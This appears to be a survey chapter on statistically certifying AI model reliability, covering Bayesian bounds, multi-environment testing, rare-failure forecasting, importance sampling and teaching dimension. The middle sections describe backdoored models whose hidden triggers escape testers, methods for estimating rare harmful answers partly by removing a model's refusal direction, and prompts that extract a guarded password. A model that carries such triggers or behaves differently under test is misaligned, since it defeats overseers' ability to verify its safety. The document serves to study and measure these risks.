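The calculations so far use only the test results. Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian analysis, because it gives a probability that the system will run without failure for some future period, and because it lets an assessor include other knowledge. They describe the system by λ, its number of failures per hour, and start with an observer who considers all values of λ equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours of testing with probability e^(−λt₀), so after a clean test the observer weights each rate in proportion to that probability. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over these weights gives

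t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion clean hours must first watch a billion clean hours. The result is almost the same for separate tests. After 10,000 clean tests, there is about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 are also clean, and about a 1% chance that the next million are.

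An observer with stronger prior beliefs can reach stronger conclusions, but Littlewood and Strigini show how strong those beliefs must be. Suppose the software has passed only 1,000 hours of testing, and the target is a 50% chance that it will run for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, an observer who put that chance at 45.8% before the test reaches the target after it, so the test adds only 4.2 percentage points.

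Littlewood and Strigini consider whether experience with similar software could justify such a prior. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, they argue, an observer who began with no opinion about the method should give the next attempt an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes, the next system would still have a 1/12 chance of missing its target. They also doubt that past projects are similar enough to a new one for the formula to apply, or that anyone has confirmed enough past successes at such high levels of reliability.

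Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argued that the lowest failure rate anyone can certify depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. They rejected some later writers' reading of the 1993 papers as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheaper computing had already made much longer tests feasible, they wrote, and once tests are long enough, doubts about the judge and the testing equipment become the main limit on confidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

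Littlewood and Strigini later also suggested another kind of prior. Careful development and proofs aim to remove all faults, so they are evidence that the software is perfect but weak evidence about whether it fails once in a million uses or once in a billion. An assessor could therefore state a probability that the failure rate is exactly zero. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue more generally that engineers should treat their confidence in dependability claims formally, since they can rarely be certain of them.

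Even in a conservative calculation, prior confidence that a model is perfect can greatly lower the estimated chance of failure. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model is perfect and has no view on how the other 10% is spread over possible failure rates. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next use fails is at most about four in a million. This maximum occurs when the whole 10% is placed on a failure rate near one in 10,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the model would have a fair chance of passing every test. An assessor with no initial opinion about the failure rate would put the chance that the next use fails at one in 10,000, about 25 times higher.

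Over a billion uses, testing gives almost no advantage. The least favourable failure rate is now about one in a hundred million. A model with that rate has a 99.99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests but is practically certain to fail at least once in a billion uses. The assessor's bound on the chance of any failure therefore stays at almost 10%, about where it was before the tests. Nearly all the assurance about long-term use has to come from whatever justified the initial 90%.

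### Several kinds of use at once

All these results assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. But a model may have many groups of users who ask for different things. Wu and colleagues call each kind of use an environment and give each its own distribution. In their problem, errors lie between 0 and 1, and the tester wants to estimate the average error in every environment to within ε. With pass/fail scoring, these averages are failure rates.

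Estimating a model's failure rate in a single environment to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 tests are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes only 299 tests, but the model must pass all of them. For a hundred environments tested separately, the same inequality gives a total of about 4.1 million tests to estimate every rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence in all hundred estimates together.

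Wu and colleagues prove that this number of tests can't in general be reduced much, because for some families of k environments any method needs on the order of k/ε² tests. In their example, each environment consists of a single input, which the model answers wrongly with probability either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε, decided by a separate coin toss for each input. To estimate an environment's failure rate to within ε, the tester must work out how its coin landed, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tests on that input. Tests on other inputs don't help, because their coin tosses were independent. If the total number of tests is much smaller than k/ε², at least one environment gets too few. Estimating only the failure rate in the worst environment doesn't reduce the number needed, since any environment could be the worst.

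Real environments often overlap, so one test can serve several of them. For example, 1,000 groups of people might use the adding model, each drawing its pairs uniformly from a different half of the million pairs. The tester can draw pairs uniformly from the whole million and, for each group, use the results for pairs in that group's half. Testing each group separately would take 1,000 times as many tests as testing one group, whereas this method takes about twice as many, plus a modest number more to allow for making 1,000 estimates at once.

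Wu and colleagues extend this to any overlapping environments by reweighting the results. The tester draws all inputs from one distribution q. To estimate the average error in an environment with distribution p, the tester multiplies each error by p(x)/q(x), which gives more weight to inputs that are more common in that environment than in the tests. A few very large weights could distort a plain average of the weighted errors, so Wu and colleagues split the weighted errors into blocks, average each block and take the median of the block averages.

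Large weights make the estimate noisier. Wu and colleagues measure this with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(p‖q) = the average of (p(x)/q(x) − 1)² when x comes from q.

It is zero when p and q are the same. In the example with halves, each weight is either 2 or 0, so the divergence is 1. For any choice of q, some environment has the largest divergence from it. The chi-squared radius, V, is the smallest value the tester can give this largest divergence by choosing q well. The number of tests needed is then at most of order

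(1 + V) × ln(k/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε.

If the environments share no inputs, 1 + V equals k and the saving disappears. Partial overlap still helps a great deal. Suppose each of a hundred environments draws 90% of its inputs from one common pool and 10% from a pool of its own. The best q takes just under half of the tests from the common pool and divides the rest equally among the hundred private pools, which makes 1 + V about 3.6 instead of 100.

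A tester cannot always avoid the logarithm in the formula. Wu and colleagues construct k environments with V no larger than 1 for which even an adaptive tester needs on the order of ln(k)/ε² queries. They also show that a tester who samples from a fixed q cannot avoid the dependence on V, provided no environment puts far more weight than q on inputs that are extremely rare under q. Without that condition, V can overstate the number of queries needed. For example, an environment might differ from q only on a set of inputs that makes up 0.1% of its use and a billionth of the tests. The divergence is then around a thousand, although ignoring those inputs would change the estimated failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

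The method also works for some infinite families of environments. For example, each input might be a string of b bits, where each bit is 1 with the same unknown probability, and each value of that probability defines an environment. Neighbouring values give nearly the same distribution, so the tester can replace the infinite family with a finite grid. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests for the whole family then grows only slightly faster than the square root of b.

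However, the tester must know every environment's distribution to calculate the weights. Wu and colleagues assume this and leave partly known environments to later work.

### When the tester doesn't know how people will use the model

Srivastava asks how well a tester can estimate deployment risk by sampling only from the test distribution. In this setup, an unsafe model differs from a safe one only on trigger inputs, which make up at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of deployment inputs. Neither symbol is an error allowance here. Losses run from 0 to 1, and L is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs.

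A passive tester draws m inputs from the test distribution and then estimates the model's average loss in deployment. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error of the estimate is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that m test inputs include no trigger when each input has probability exactly ε of being one. Without a trigger, the two models give the same answers, so the tester makes the same estimate for both. Their true losses in deployment differ by at least δL, so the tester's errors on the two models add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2. Multiplying this average by the chance of seeing no trigger gives a bound of (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m, twice as large as the one Srivastava states.

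Let ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5, L = 1 and m = 10,000. Then one test input in 100,000 is a trigger, compared with half of deployment inputs. The chance of seeing no trigger during testing is about 90.5%, so Srivastava's bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The tester's estimate of a failure rate that is either 0 or at least 50% will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the models, and by nearly 23 points according to the sharper bound. Guessing 25% without running any tests would be off by 25 points whether the rate is 0 or exactly 50%.

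The rule of three is still correct in this example. After 10,000 clean tests, the tester certifies a failure rate of at most 0.03% on test inputs, and the unsafe model's true rate on them is 0.001%. But this model fails on half of its inputs in deployment. The tester would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including a trigger. The number of tests needed falls in proportion as triggers become more common, and Srivastava calculates that 2,996 are enough if one test input in a thousand is a trigger.

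A tester who knows how much deployment differs from the tests can bound the failure rate in deployment. Suppose no set of inputs is more than w times as common in deployment as in the tests. The failure rate in deployment is then at most w times the failure rate on test inputs. If m tests produce no failures, the bound is about 3w/m, which is 0.3% for w = 10 and m = 10,000. In the trigger example, w is at least 50,000, so the same number of tests gives a bound of at least 1,500%, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

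An adaptive tester might think of the triggers and try them directly. Srivastava's lower bound for such testers is much weaker:

(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

With the same ε, L and m, this bound is about 0.000002, roughly 50,000 times smaller than the passive bound. It scales with ε because he scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so every query has probability ε of hitting one, however cleverly the tester chooses it. But random scattering also means that triggers make up, on average, only a fraction ε of deployment inputs. The expected difference between the safe and unsafe models is then εL, so there is no large deployment risk for the tester to miss.

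Srivastava gets a large gap against adaptive testers only by adding a cryptographic assumption. The model's deployer holds a secret that lets them produce triggers at will. A tester without the secret has almost no chance of finding a trigger with any feasible amount of computing. The result also requires that the tester can't run the model's internal trigger check in the forward direction, because doing so would let them make triggers without the secret.

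## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

If a model passes ten thousand tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 0.03%, but that rate would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To estimate much lower rates without billions of tests, the tester can measure how close the model came to failing on each test and extrapolate from the nearest failures. This assumes that the worst failures continue a pattern already visible in the tests. The tester can also sample from a distribution in which failures are more common and then correct the estimate for the change, but this works well only if the tester knows roughly which inputs cause failures.

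### Extrapolating from near misses

Suppose a language model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test set. Some of those refusals may have been practically certain, while others had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being a harmful answer instead. A pass/fail record hides this difference. Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities of the test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n deployment prompts. Their method has four steps:

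1. Find the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the fraction of all prompts that score higher, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, the point that one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

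For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4, with the scores in between lying on a straight line. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and along the line it halves again each time n grows tenfold:

| One prompt in … | has an elicitation probability of at least | Score ψ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 | −2.91 | tests |
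| 1,000 | 10^−4 | −2.22 | tests |
| 10,000 | 10^−2 | −1.53 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1 | −0.83 | forecast |

With one answer per prompt, the tester would have had only about a 0.6% chance of seeing a harmful answer in the 1,000 tests. If the line stays straight as far as 100,000 deployment prompts, the chance that at least one of them produces a harmful answer is about 43%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the highest of n independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, the shape must belong to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which log S is nearly a straight line at high scores. They motivate this choice by analogy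 with training, where a model's loss tends to follow a power law in the amount of compute used. They suggest that trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability might follow a power law too.

The theorem gives no minimum n for the limiting shape to be a good approximation. Assuming that log S is a straight line is also stronger than assuming the Gumbel family. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that maxima of normally distributed scores approach a Gumbel distribution even though their log S is curved.

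### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues checked the method on deployments small enough to measure. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, then divided the prompts into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They made forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

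The forecast of the highest elicitation probability in deployment was within one order of magnitude of the truth in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores and extrapolates, was too low in 72%. Jones and colleagues call this baseline log-normal because it treats −log p as log-normally distributed. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

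The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If the 72% figure and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With a larger test set of 1,000 prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts, the average error fell to 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Most of these experiments also used more information than a black-box tester has. The behaviour was usually one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, and Jones and colleagues calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigned to each successive token, or piece of text. A tester who sees only sampled answers has to estimate p by repeating each prompt, and 100 repetitions will seldom reveal a p far below 1%. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated p this way for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 or 500 answers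 per prompt. In cases where some deployment prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but no test prompt did, the forecasts predicted that a deployment prompt would exceed 0.5 75% of the time.

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only the effect of increasing the number of prompts, and they note that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. They also leave error margins to later work, so their forecasts do not guarantee a bound on failures even when the assumptions hold.

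Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among another 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

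They trace such errors to three causes. First, a line fitted to ten random points is inexact even if the tail is perfectly straight, and with the usual way of estimating S this error tends to make forecasts too high. Second, if the tail curves, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. Third, deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. The line then describes only the common prompts, and the forecast may be far too low.

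### A failure with no near misses

The adding model shows how wrong a rare kind of input can make a forecast. Suppose its answers vary randomly, and the tester can read off the exact probability of a wrong answer for any pair they try. One pair in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−40, and one in 10,000 has at least 10^−20. The scores lie on a straight line, and extending it gives a forecast of 10^−5 for the worst of the million pairs.

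A second adding model has the same probabilities, except that it always gets 417 + 586 wrong. A set of 10,000 random tests will almost certainly miss that pair, so the ten highest scores will lie on the same line as before, and the forecast will again be 10^−5. That forecast is right for the first model but 100,000 times too low for the second.

The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the problem, because the fit is perfect. Checking the forecast on 90,000 more pairs, as Jones and colleagues did with prompts, would probably not help either. Those pairs would have only a 9% chance of including 417 + 586, and without it the forecast would look excellent. Testing still more pairs would teach the tester more about the other 999,999, but their probabilities are no evidence about this one.

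The forecast remains useful for a moderate number of random uses. The sum 417 + 586 will probably never come up in 10,000 random sums, so ignoring it usually does no harm, but it probably will come up in a million. Someone who wants to know the worst case over every allowed pair can't ignore it, however few sums the model is given. Extrapolation can bound that worst case only if the tester has some reason to think that severe failures always come with milder ones that are common enough to show up in the tests.

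Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate, instead of improving the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce it. In one experiment, a system prompt told a small language model to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract the password were so rare that the test set usually contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. However, the training included examples of the rare prompts, and the new test prompts were all of kinds used in training, so a fault on a kind of input left out of training would remain hidden.

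### Sampling where failures are likelier

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate under one distribution by drawing inputs from another. The weights work as they did for several kinds of use at once, but here the tester chooses the sampling distribution, q, to make failures more common. The failure rate in real use is the sum of D(x)e(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

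R = sum of q(x) × [D(x)/q(x)] × e(x) over every x in X.

The failure rate under D equals the average of [D(x)/q(x)] × e(x) when x comes from q, so the tester estimates it by adding up the weights D(x)/q(x) of the failures and dividing by the number of tests. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the procedure, provided only that q can produce every failing input that D can.

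Suppose the adding model gets 10 of the million pairs wrong, and all ten are doubles such as 347 + 347. Under uniform use the failure rate is 0.001%, and 10,000 uniform tests would find no failures about 90% of the time. A tester who suspects doubles can draw half of the 10,000 tests from the 1,000 doubles and half from all million pairs. This finds about 50 failures. Doubles are about 500 times as common in these tests as in use, so each failure gets a weight of about 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 0.001%, with a standard error of about 14% of the true rate. Uniform sampling would need five million tests to be as accurate.

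Suppose instead that the model gets every double right and fails only on 417 + 586. The 10,000 tests then have a 0.5% chance of including that pair, half the chance with uniform tests. If they include it, the estimate is 0.02%, which is 200 times too high. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. These errors cancel on average, so the estimate is still unbiased, but a tester who runs the procedure once has a 99.5% chance of getting zero.

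A clean run also gives a weaker bound, because some pairs are twice as common in use as under q. Passing 10,000 tests now bounds the failure rate at 0.06% rather than 0.03%. Concentrating on doubles therefore makes the estimate more accurate if the failures are there, but gives less assurance about the other pairs.

In theory, the perfect q draws only failing inputs, in proportion to how common they are in use. Every test would then fail with a weight of exactly R, so a single test would be enough to find R. But a tester would already have to know where all the failures are to construct this q.

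### Rare harmful answers to a single prompt

The same calculation works for a model's random answers to one fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much testers miss when they look at one answer per prompt. They gave five language models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 10,000 random ones. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

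| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but by 1,000 answers per request it gave them to more. A developer who compares the models on one answer per request could therefore choose the one that is riskier in heavy use.

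Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often. The average difference between the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing. They partly remove that direction from the activations while the copy writes its answer. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by its probability under the sampling procedure. For instance, if these probabilities are one in 100,000 and one in 10, the answer counts as 0.0001 of a harmful answer.

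Removing more of the refusal direction produces more harmful answers, but the original model would be less likely to write them. A few answers can then determine most of the estimate, which makes it erratic. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the altered model with the original, or by switching to the original after the first part of the answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

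The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers from the altered model were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. But direct sampling with 10,000 answers can't check estimates far below one in 10,000, and some published estimates are as low as 10^−12. The method could also miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives, just as the tests that concentrated on doubles missed 417 + 586.

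This method also requires more than black-box access. The tester needs the model's weights to alter its activations, and has to calculate how likely the original model was to produce each sampled answer. Angell and colleagues suggest that later methods might need less access.

Angell and colleagues found that a model's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to one wording of a request is a poor guide to its probability for another. They had a language model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without trying to make the requests more effective. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimate rose from 5 × 10^−12 to 0.0015. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 tries per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave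 at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimate for each request.

To predict risk on new prompts, Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to estimate the risk in the other 70%. If F(τ) is the fraction of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is about 1 − F(τ)^n. The predictions were close, but because the formula has no fitted tail, it can't estimate risk above the highest elicitation probability in the tests. For any τ above that value, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however large n is. Jones and colleagues fit a line so that they can estimate risk in that range. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using their own estimates of p as input to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

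### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting avoids choosing q in advance. It requires a score that measures how close each input comes to failure, and it breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a version that chooses the score levels during the run. The tester starts with a random sample of inputs, discards those with low scores and replaces them with copies of the rest. Each copy then takes random steps that must keep its score above the current level, so that the sample spreads out again. The tester raises the level and repeats these steps until the level reaches failure. The estimated failure rate is the product of the fractions that survived each round.

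For example, suppose a tenth of inputs survive each of six rounds, so the failure rate is one in a million. If each round used 1,000 inputs and the random steps worked as well as drawing fresh inputs, the standard error would be about 23% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need 18.5 million tests to match that error. In practice, the random steps take many extra queries, but usually far fewer than 18.5 million.

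Webb and colleagues applied this method to computer vision models in *A statistical approach to assessing neural network robustness* (2019). Like any splitting method, it defines its levels using a score that changes as inputs get closer to failure. A model that adds every pair of numbers correctly except 417 + 586 provides no such score. Its error is zero on every other pair, including 417 + 585 and 418 + 586, so the tester has no basis for choosing which pairs to keep.

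*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the answers a model gives to one prompt. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. Suppose that at the first pause, 98 of 100 partial answers look like refusals and two have begun to comply. The method makes 50 copies from each group and adjusts their weights so that the groups' totals stay at 0.98 and 0.02. Each refusing answer now counts for 0.0196 and each complying one for 0.0004. The original model then continues all 100, and the estimate is the total weight of the answers that end up harmful. This puts more of the computation into answers that are likelier to become harmful, without needing an altered model to write them.

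Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the partial answers are grouped, though poor groupings make it less accurate. A tester can also reuse the same answers for a new definition of harm, whereas an altered model designed to produce one kind of failure may rarely produce another. In their experiments, the method was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. They group the partial answers using the model's internal activations, but the proof doesn't require this, so a tester who can make the model continue a partial answer could in principle group them by text alone.

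*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for studying rare behaviour and estimating how often it occurs. According to Angell and colleagues, the method takes random steps through possible answers, favouring those that a judge gives extreme scores. They say the paper's experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

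All these sampling methods work by producing failures or something close to them. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this could be dangerous if the failures are severe, and give that danger as a reason to study extrapolation instead.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested both approaches on failures caused by rare inputs. It used three small language models and eight artificial input distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and could run the model 65,536 times. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution.

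Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the chosen token more likely, using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output. These methods generally gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat direct sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling has to find actual examples of the failure. If no search can find one, the estimate will probably be zero.

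When a failure is too rare to appear in the tests, some proposed methods estimate its probability by extrapolating from the model's activations. One method splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sampled inputs, then combines every first part with every second part. From n inputs this gives n² artificial activations, so 65,536 inputs would give about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the fraction of these that would make the model choose the token that counts as a failure. It can be above zero even if none of the real inputs made the model choose that token.

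The calculation treats the two parts as independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu found that this assumption makes Wu and Hilton's method tend to overestimate the probabilities of rare events. They instead fit a distribution to the activations and apply multilevel splitting to it. In models with one and four layers, their method was less biased and did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Wu and Hilton's method could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because its errors were usually overestimates.

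These methods can miss an isolated fault too, even though they use the model's internal activations. Suppose the adding model detects 417 + 586 with one internal value that is zero for every other pair. If that pair is not among the sampled inputs, the value is zero in all the recorded activations and in every combination of their parts. A distribution fitted to those activations therefore provides no information about what happens when the value is nonzero.

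## Function classes that a few tests can pin down

The fault at 417 + 586 has survived every method so far because the tester could never rule out a model that has it. Suppose now that the tester knows the form of the model. For some fixed numbers α, β and γ, its answer to the pair (a, b) is always

αa + βb + γ.

The correct adder has α = β = 1 and γ = 0. Three tests are now enough to show whether the model adds all million pairs correctly. If it gets 0 + 0 right, γ is 0. If it also gets 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 right, α and β are both 1. No model of this form fails only on 417 + 586, so this class doesn't contain the faulty model g that the two-model argument requires.

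The choice of tests matters. A tester could try all 1,000 doubles, from 0 + 0 to 999 + 999, and still miss a model that returns 2a, which is wrong on every other pair. Two tests are never enough, because some wrong model of this form is correct on every pair along the line through them. Random tests work very well, though, because a wrong model can be right only on pairs along one line. That line contains at most 1,000 of the million pairs, so a single random test exposes the model with a probability of at least 99.9%.

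If the judge allows small errors, the tested pairs should also be far apart. Suppose it accepts any answer within 0.01 of the correct sum. A model that passes on 0 + 0, 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 could still be off by almost 40 on 999 + 999, because errors in α and β are multiplied by the numbers being added. Passing on 0 + 0, 999 + 0 and 0 + 999 limits the error to 0.03 on every pair, and adding 999 + 999 as a fourth test limits it to 0.01.

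### How many tests a class requires

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many labelled examples a teacher must show before only one function in a known class fits them all. Some functions in a class take more examples than others. The teaching dimension of a class C is the number for the hardest one:

TD(C) = the maximum, over every f in C, of the length of the shortest list of labelled inputs that only f fits.

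A tester already knows which function is correct, so they need only that function's teaching dimension within the class C, which is the smallest number of tests that can distinguish it from every other function in C. For the correct adder among models of the form αa + βb + γ, this number is 3.

A guaranteed certificate takes exactly this many tests. If the tests rule out every function in C except f, a model in C that passes them must be f. If they leave some other function g, g would pass too. Adaptive testing doesn't lower the number, because a perfect model always gives the answers the tester expects, so the tester could have chosen every test in advance. A tester who accepts a small chance of certifying a wrong model can sometimes use fewer tests, as the single random test above shows.

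Certifying a known function can take far fewer tests than discovering an unknown one. Suppose a model should answer "yes" when a is between 200 and 499 and b is between 300 and 799, and the tester knows that its "yes" answers fill some rectangle on the grid of pairs. Goldman and Kearns show that a box in d dimensions takes 2 + 2d tests, or six here. The tester checks two opposite corners, (200, 300) and (499, 799), and the four pairs just outside them, (199, 300), (200, 299), (500, 799) and (499, 800). Every other rectangle excludes one of those corners or includes one of the outside pairs. Someone who didn't know the ranges would first have to find a "yes", which could take nearly a million queries if the rectangle might be a single pair.

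Learning theorists usually measure a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. VC dimension largely determines how many random examples a learner needs to reach a small average error, but it is a poor guide to how many tests certification takes. One example is the class that contains the zero function, which marks no pair as a failure, and the million functions that each mark one pair. Its VC dimension is only 1, since no function in the class marks two pairs. Learning is trivial because a learner who always guesses the zero function is wrong on at most one pair in a million. But to certify the zero function, the tester must try every pair, since each test rules out just one of the million alternatives.

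Goldman and Kearns point out that no class of the same size could require more tests, because N − 1 tests are always enough for a class of N functions. They also prove that removing one function from such an extreme class reduces the teaching dimension to 1. Here that function is the zero function, which has no fault and takes a million tests to certify. Each of the others takes one test, because a failure on its marked pair identifies it.

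The VC dimension can also be larger than the number of tests needed to identify a function. In another of their constructions, each of 1,024 functions answers 1 on an input where all the others answer 0, so one test identifies it. The functions are numbered from 0 to 1,023, and each one's answers on ten other inputs give its number in binary. The class can therefore label those ten inputs in all 1,024 possible ways, so its VC dimension is 10.

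### Polynomials, parities and rules

Two different polynomials of degree at most d in one variable agree on at most d inputs, because their difference has at most d roots. So d + 1 tests determine such a polynomial. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) uses this standard fact as a contrast to neural networks. A polynomial in two variables takes (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 tests, one for each coefficient, which is three tests for d = 1 and 66 for d = 10. Fewer tests are usually enough to catch a wrong polynomial if the inputs are chosen at random. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a wrong polynomial of degree 10 gives the right sum on at most 1% of the million pairs.

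How much a few tests can establish about a polynomial depends almost entirely on knowing its degree. The product of all the factors (a − i) with i from 0 to 999 except 417, and all the factors (b − j) with j from 0 to 999 except 586, is zero on every pair except (417, 586). Adding a multiple of this product to a + b gives a polynomial that is wrong only on 417 + 586, by any amount we choose. It has degree 1,998, and no polynomial of lower degree can fail on exactly one pair. Knowing only that the degree is at most 1,998 rules out nothing, because some polynomial within that limit fits any set of answers to the million pairs.

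The design of some networks limits the degree of the polynomial they compute. If each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs, a network with three such layers computes a polynomial of degree at most 8, whatever its weights. On greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, such a polynomial has up to 3.7 × 10^18 coefficients, and being certain it is correct would take that many tests. A single random image, with each pixel drawn from 256 shades, would expose a wrong polynomial about 97% of the time. But this helps only if the correct function is also a polynomial of degree at most 8 and the network is supposed to match it exactly. Nobody has such a formula for recognising handwritten digits, and a trained network that only approximated one would probably fail the first test.

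Parity functions can also be identified with few tests. A parity function takes n bits and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset are 1. A tester can find the subset with n tests, each setting one bit to 1 and the rest to 0. With fewer than n tests, some wrong parity function always passes. Goldman and Kearns prove a more general bound for any class in which the exclusive-or of two functions is also in the class. Each well-chosen test eliminates at least half of the remaining wrong functions, so the number of tests needed is at most about the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in the class.

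Wu and colleagues contrast parities with the circuits in their impossibility theorem, because random tests catch a wrong parity quickly. A wrong parity disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs. Flipping a bit that only one of the two parities depends on changes that parity's answer and not the other's, so the inputs form pairs in which the functions agree on one input and disagree on the other. Five random tests therefore miss a wrong parity only one time in 32. There are 2^100 parities on 100 bits, and just as many inputs where a circuit could have a single fault, but that fault affects only one input instead of half of them.

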